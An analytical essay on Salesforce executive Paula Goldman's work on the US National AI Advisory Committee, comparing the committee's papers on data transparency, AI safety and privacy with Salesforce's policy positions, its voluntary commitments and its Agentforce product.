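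Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published an opening statement titled *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*. Jernite proposed a minimum transparency standard that would start with disclosing which data sources go into each dataset used to develop a system. Jernite accepted that this would not be enough for full accountability, but argued that other forms of regulation would depend on it.

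The working group summarized the discussion that May in NAIAC's *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024). It reported that data transparency had no shared definition, but that there were examples to learn from. Jon Iwata of the Data and Trust Alliance presented eight standards for recording details such as where data came from, who has rights to it and how it is meant to be used. Jeffery Smith of the Department of Health and Human Services described a federal rule that requires basic information about the algorithms in health software, so that clinicians can judge them for themselves.

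The speakers also discussed two objections to disclosure, privacy and trade secrets. Meghan Dierks of the health data company Komodo Health explained that data needs enough context to be useful, but too much can let someone identify a patient. Health software companies had raised the trade secrets objection too, and Smith answered that the government was not asking them to "give away the store", only to say where it was.

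The later paper goes a little further than the FAQs, in which Goldman's earlier group had only treated the protection of intellectual property as a reasonable concern. It reports that a minimum standard can protect trade secrets and still give users useful information. But the findings are those of the speakers, and the paper is non-decisional. The committee did not recommend a standard or ask the government to require one.

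### The May 2024 papers on safety and privacy

The same working group drew on the expert panels of March 5, 2024 to prepare NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which does contain formal recommendations. Its main argument is that safety depends on how people use an AI system as well as on the model itself. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin has a technical fault, but a language model may work perfectly and still do harm when someone uses it to write a convincing phishing email.

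The committee wanted the new AI Safety Institute at NIST to look at simple decision systems as well as frontier models, and at discrimination and other present harms as well as possible catastrophes. In October 2023, the committee had already asked the government not to overlook less advanced systems.

Its second recommendation was substantial federal funding for research into how to measure the risks. The committee cited a Georgetown University estimate that research on AI safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research worldwide, and a finding that 86 percent of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. Even red-teaming, one of the better-established methods, had no agreed standards for reporting results.

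The case for more research is strong. The advice to take a broad view is harder to use, because the committee did not suggest what the institute should do first. A new body with limited money and staff cannot study everything from biased hiring software to biological weapons at once. The committee described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "largely speculative" for now. That could have been a reason to put present harms first, but the committee warned only against concentrating on one kind of risk at the expense of the others.

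The papers on safety and data transparency credit the same six contributors: Goldman, Haven, Ho, Llorens, Montgomery and O'Sullivan. Goldman is listed first because the names are in alphabetical order. A quorum of the committee approved both papers, but neither includes a vote count or any member's vote.

The group also planned a recommendation on data privacy, which the committee issued that May as *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government*. According to NAIAC's February minutes, it was meant to address the problem that privacy rules limit the personal data agencies can collect, but an agency that does not know the race or gender of the people it serves cannot easily check whether it treats them equally. The minutes attribute the project to the working group as a whole, and Goldman's membership does not show that Goldman wrote any of it.

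## How did the committee's work fit Salesforce's own policy positions?

Salesforce and the committee agreed on much, especially the value of NIST's risk framework. They differed most over legislation, as Salesforce publicly supported binding AI rules and a federal privacy law, while the committee's main proposals for companies were voluntary. But Salesforce had a lot at stake in the details of any law, above all in how it would divide duties between AI companies and their customers.

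### Rules for the company and its customers

Salesforce published five guidelines for generative AI on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Goldman and Kathy Baxter, Salesforce's principal architect of ethical AI, based them on the company's older Trusted AI Principles (Goldman and Baxter, 2023, *Generative AI*). Few companies would object to the five headings, which are accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. The examples in the newsroom version, Salesforce's *Generative AI*, are more informative. Salesforce would prevent some tasks from being fully automated, such as putting code into a live product without human review. It would also obtain consent to use training data, label content that an AI system delivers on its own, and prefer smaller models where possible.

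That August, Salesforce released an acceptable use policy for its AI products. Goldman supervised the writing, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy*. Customers may not use the products to make deepfakes, predict protected characteristics such as race, or automate decisions with legal effects. CIO Dive reported that the bans extend to other companies' services linked to Salesforce. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also lists weapons development and individualized advice of the kind that licensed professionals give as banned uses. These rules are stricter than the guidelines because customers have to accept them, though Salesforce wrote them and can change them.

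### What Salesforce wanted from governments

In a post on July 12, 2023, Eric Loeb, Salesforce's governance chief, wrote that the company supported "tailored, risk-based" rules (Salesforce, 2023). Under these rules, a chatbot that teaches college students to cook should face less oversight than a tool that helps diagnose patients. Loeb also wrote that licenses or notifications "can serve a useful role" if regulators based them on risk and left room for new competitors.

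Salesforce had sent comments to the White House science office and to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying how to hold AI companies accountable. Loeb's post mentions both submissions but does not summarize them. Salesforce's was one of about 1,447 comments that NTIA received (NTIA, 2023).

Goldman and Loeb responded to the 2023 executive order two days after President Biden signed it. In the response, Salesforce asked for comprehensive privacy legislation and argued that policy should address "AI systems, not just models", because the data and the application matter too.

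Goldman also called for legislation in interviews. In Barcelona in early 2024, she told CNBC (2024) that it was very important for American lawmakers to agree on AI laws and pass them soon. She expected states to write their own laws if there was no federal one, which she called "very suboptimal". She welcomed the EU's AI Act, a binding law, and Salesforce commended it in a statement less than two weeks later. Loeb had already praised the Act to Tech Monitor for its ability to evolve with the technology.

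In May 2024, Salesforce released a policy framework for what it calls enterprise AI, meaning AI built for and used by businesses. In its announcement, *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach* (2024), the company asked governments to take account of how enterprise AI differs from consumer AI. It argued that business tools have narrower purposes, usually run on curated data, and come with contracts that customers can negotiate.

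That October, Salesforce's UK chief urged the British government not to regulate all AI companies in the same way. The analyst Bola Rotibi replied in CNBC's *Salesforce's UK chief urges government not to regulate all AI companies* (2024) that concerns about consent, privacy and transparency "apply at all levels". Rotibi has the better argument on privacy, since people whose data a bank feeds into an AI system had no say in the bank's contract with Salesforce. But Rotibi also thought regulators might have more confidence in the compliance measures of companies like Salesforce.

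### The voluntary commitments

Salesforce signed the voluntary commitments in the second round, on September 12, 2023, alongside Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Of the eight, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce had someone on the committee.

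The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which they signed, contains eight pledges. Companies promised to red-team new models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply advanced AI to problems such as climate change. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) noted that none of the pledges were legally binding. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

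The pledges were narrower than the list suggests. Where a pledge mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the best one the signing company had already produced. A month later, in its paper on off-frontier systems, the committee criticized wording that covered only models beyond the *industry's* frontier. The wording Salesforce signed was better in one respect, because it could cover a new Salesforce model that was far behind the industry's leaders. But it left a large gap for a company that recommends small models, because it excluded Salesforce's existing models and any new one that was smaller and weaker than its best.

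Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) reported a year later that the company had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, and had cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35 percent in one marketing feature. Its ethics staff had completed more than 350 product reviews. These figures show real activity, but they are hard to judge without knowing how many products went untested or how bad the marketing feature's outputs were to begin with. On public reporting, Salesforce pointed to model cards (short descriptions of how a model works and what it is for) for some of its predictive models, although the commitments were about generative ones.

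### Five points of comparison

| Matter | The committee | Salesforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Wanted agencies to use it and contractors to adopt it or something similar | Endorsed it and made a guide for customers | Agreement |
| Voluntary or binding duties | Made mainly voluntary proposals for companies | Supported risk-based laws | Difference |
| Developer and deployer | Described the problem in a non-decisional document | Proposed definitions and duties | Agreement on the problem, committee silent on the answer |
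| Privacy and data transparency | Advised on data held by agencies; recommended no standard for training data | Wanted a federal privacy law and documentation for customers | Difference on privacy law, silence on a public data standard |
| Open-weight models | Wanted NIST to develop shared tests | Offered customers a choice of models but proposed no rules | Salesforce silent |

Salesforce and the committee agreed on NIST's framework, but that does not show that Goldman brought either one's view to the other. The company had other connections to NIST. Baxter was a visiting AI fellow there, according to TechRepublic, and told Tech Brew (2024) that she had given "a ton of feedback" on NIST's update for generative AI. Salesforce employees also joined working groups in the consortium attached to NIST's safety institute. Nearly everyone in Washington who worked on AI policy spoke well of the framework.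 The committee's idea of pressing contractors to adopt it would be a harder test of agreement, because Salesforce sells to the government, but the company's policy papers do not discuss that idea.

Salesforce went further in public than the committee did on binding duties, so the committee's caution did not simply copy the company's public position. Loeb saw a possible role for licenses three months before the Center for AI Policy asked the committee to support them, and the committee did not take up the idea. Goldman wanted Congress to legislate at a time when the committee had recommended no new law regulating AI companies.

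A company can still support regulation without having to change much, depending on what the rules cover. Salesforce wanted a narrow definition of high-risk AI, centered on uses such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement, and automated decisions about credit or jobs. Its own use policy already bans customers from automating decisions with legal effects, so a law built on that definition would not affect many of its ordinary products. In 2024, the company's head of federal government affairs told Computer Weekly that Salesforce talks to politicians about certainty, privacy and a risk-based framework, and that he felt confident that under such guidelines "we're going to clear the hurdles".

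### Who should be responsible?

The split between developers and deployers matters most to Salesforce's business. The company builds some models, offers other companies' models through its platform, and sells tools that customers adapt. Salesforce (2025) proposed three roles in the policy papers that one of its lobbyists sent to contacts in the German parliament in April 2025. A developer designs or produces an AI system, a deployer uses or modifies one, and a distributor builds someone else's system into a product without substantially changing it. One company can have all three roles.

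Suppose a retailer uses a Salesforce product to help choose job applicants. Under Salesforce's proposal, Salesforce, as the developer, would supply documentation on the system and its proper use. The retailer, as the deployer, would assess the model, tell applicants about it, publish how it reaches its decisions, and make sure a person makes the final choice. If Salesforce were only passing on another company's model, it would mainly have to explain how it handles data.

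A good argument for this is that the retailer knows what the tool is for and controls the data that goes into it, while Salesforce may not know the tool's purpose or what data it uses. Salesforce also argued that legally requiring software suppliers to monitor their customers' data would give more people access to personal information and give attackers more ways to reach it.

A customer may have no practical way to examine a model it did not build, which is the proposal's weakness. A retailer can read a model card but can't easily find out why the system ranks certain applicants lower. Salesforce accepted part of this point in 2023, when Loeb wrote that generative AI developers should be accountable for how they train their models and on what data. But the proposal still gives customers many of the duties that would be hardest to carry out in a high-risk case.

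The committee did not endorse this division. Goldman's generative AI group had only noted the problem of shared accountability in its FAQs. Goldman may have raised the problem, but so might the members from Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon, whose employers also have it.

### Privacy, data and open models

On privacy, Salesforce was closer to the four dissenting members, who had asked Congress for a privacy law, than to the Year 1 report. The company had long supported nationwide privacy protections (Salesforce, 2023), and in May 2024 it welcomed a draft bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, as "critical progress". This position also suits its business. Salesforce makes its money from software subscriptions and tells customers that their data "is not our product", so a strict privacy law would probably hurt it less than companies that depend on advertising.

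Salesforce was vaguer about training data. It wanted developers to give customers documentation and everyone to tell users clearly what happens to their data. It did not call for developers to publish the sources of their training data, the minimum that Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face proposed at the panel Goldman moderated in February 2024. In its 2025 report to the OECD, Salesforce wrote that it bans certain datasets, which it did not name, and does not scrape the web. The same report lists Salesforce as an active member of the Data & Trust Alliance, whose Jon Iwata had presented data standards at Goldman's panel, though there is nothing improper in that connection.

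Salesforce's two policy papers propose no rules for open-weight models. The company describes its platform as "model agnostic", meaning customers can bring in models from other suppliers, and says it tests open-source models on its own equipment. Restrictions on open models would therefore reduce its customers' choice, and better public tests would help Salesforce. The committee's October 2023 advice would have suited the company well, but also universities and small companies.

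### Working knowledge or self-interest?

Committee members from companies know things the government does not, because their employers build the systems, see how customers use them and learn where safeguards fail. Salesforce's red-teaming and product reviews are the kind of experience an AI committee should hear about.

But the committee's documents did not always include this knowledge. The gap in the FAQs about toxic training data is one example. Members from companies are not much help to a committee if they cannot share what their companies know.

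The opposing view is that company members prefer light, voluntary rules because these suit their employers. The four dissenting members came close to saying this when they asked the country to put rights ahead of "corporate concerns", though they did not accuse any colleague of acting for an employer. Carey (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission*, made a related criticism of the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-backed body that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs. He wrote that "industry executives are not policy makers" and cannot substitute for absent governments. He also saw Benioff's role as a sign that the enterprise software industry wants to shape AI rules from the inside.

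This criticism only partly fits the National AI Advisory Committee. The US government appointed its members and was free to ignore their advice, so the committee was clearly distinct from the government. Members also had to follow conflict-of-interest rules, although these cover finances rather than ways of thinking.

The committee's main proposals for companies were voluntary. That fits the self-interest view, but a simpler explanation is that a committee with such varied members could agree on little else. Salesforce also publicly supported legislation, which counts against the idea that it wanted no law at all. The self-interest view is more convincing about the details that determine who pays for compliance, such as who counts as a deployer or what counts as high risk, but the committee mostly did not address those.

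The dates don't show who influenced whom either. The committee warned against letting existential risk crowd out present concerns in October 2023, before Goldman and Loeb wrote on November 1 that "fears of the future" should not prevent action today. Goldman and Loeb also wanted policy to cover whole systems and not only models, and the committee argued much the same in its AI safety paper six months later. But Janet Haven and Liz O'Sullivan, two of the committee's strongest advocates for rights, helped prepare that paper, so support for the idea was not limited to industry.

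Goldman sat on the committee as an individual, but Salesforce used her membership as a credential in its lobbying. Loeb wrote in a 2023 post that "Salesforce representatives" were taking part in the committee, and the paper on AI agents that the company sent to Berlin lists the committee among Salesforce's "government partnerships".

### Goldman and Benioff in 2026

Goldman's public remarks have moved from generative AI toward what people should let AI do by itself. In April 2024, at a conference covered in Fortune's *The next AI winter could be caused by users’ trust issues* (2024), she said AI should work alongside humans as a copilot and not run on autopilot. Six months later, Salesforce released Agentforce, a product for building AI agents that can plan and carry out a series of steps on their own.

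The company reconciles the two by having customers decide in advance which actions an agent may take and when it must hand a task to a person. In *How we build trusted AI*, Salesforce also tells designers to encourage human review before "high-impact actions". This is weaker oversight than a copilot suggests, since nobody checks most of what the agent does. That is probably fine for answering routine customer questions, but for anything more serious, a lot depends on whether the customer has chosen the limits well.

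Salesforce's policy message changed along with its product. In its paper on agents, the company still supported risk-based rules and privacy law but wrote that it was time to "think beyond regulating how AI is built and used". It asked governments for adoption funds, easier procurement and a chief AI officer who would argue for an "AI-first" approach, whereas the committee's version of that job had included managing the risks.

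Goldman's book *Manage the Machine*, published on September 15, 2026, advises managers on which tasks they can safely hand to AI, where people should take the lead, and what guardrails they need. She argues that human judgment matters more as AI gets more powerful. She takes no position on legislation in her description of the book.

The same day, during Salesforce's annual conference, Benioff dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity but said companies must be held responsible for their products "before people are hurt" (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies and pointed instead to product liability law, under which a carmaker is liable if a vehicle malfunctions. That law mostly works after someone has been hurt, although the threat of a lawsuit can make companies more careful beforehand. It could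 put more responsibility on the maker of an AI system than Salesforce's policy papers do, at least when the fault lies in the product and not in how a customer used it.

Benioff also said that "only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab" and concluded that they must hold themselves responsible for safety. But outsiders' lack of knowledge is a good reason to let them inspect the labs.

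Goldman and Benioff agree that people, and the companies they run, must answer for what AI does. Goldman wanted Congress to act in 2024, while Benioff would not endorse government regulation in that 2026 interview. It is hard to call this a disagreement, because they spoke two and a half years apart and Goldman may have changed her mind since.
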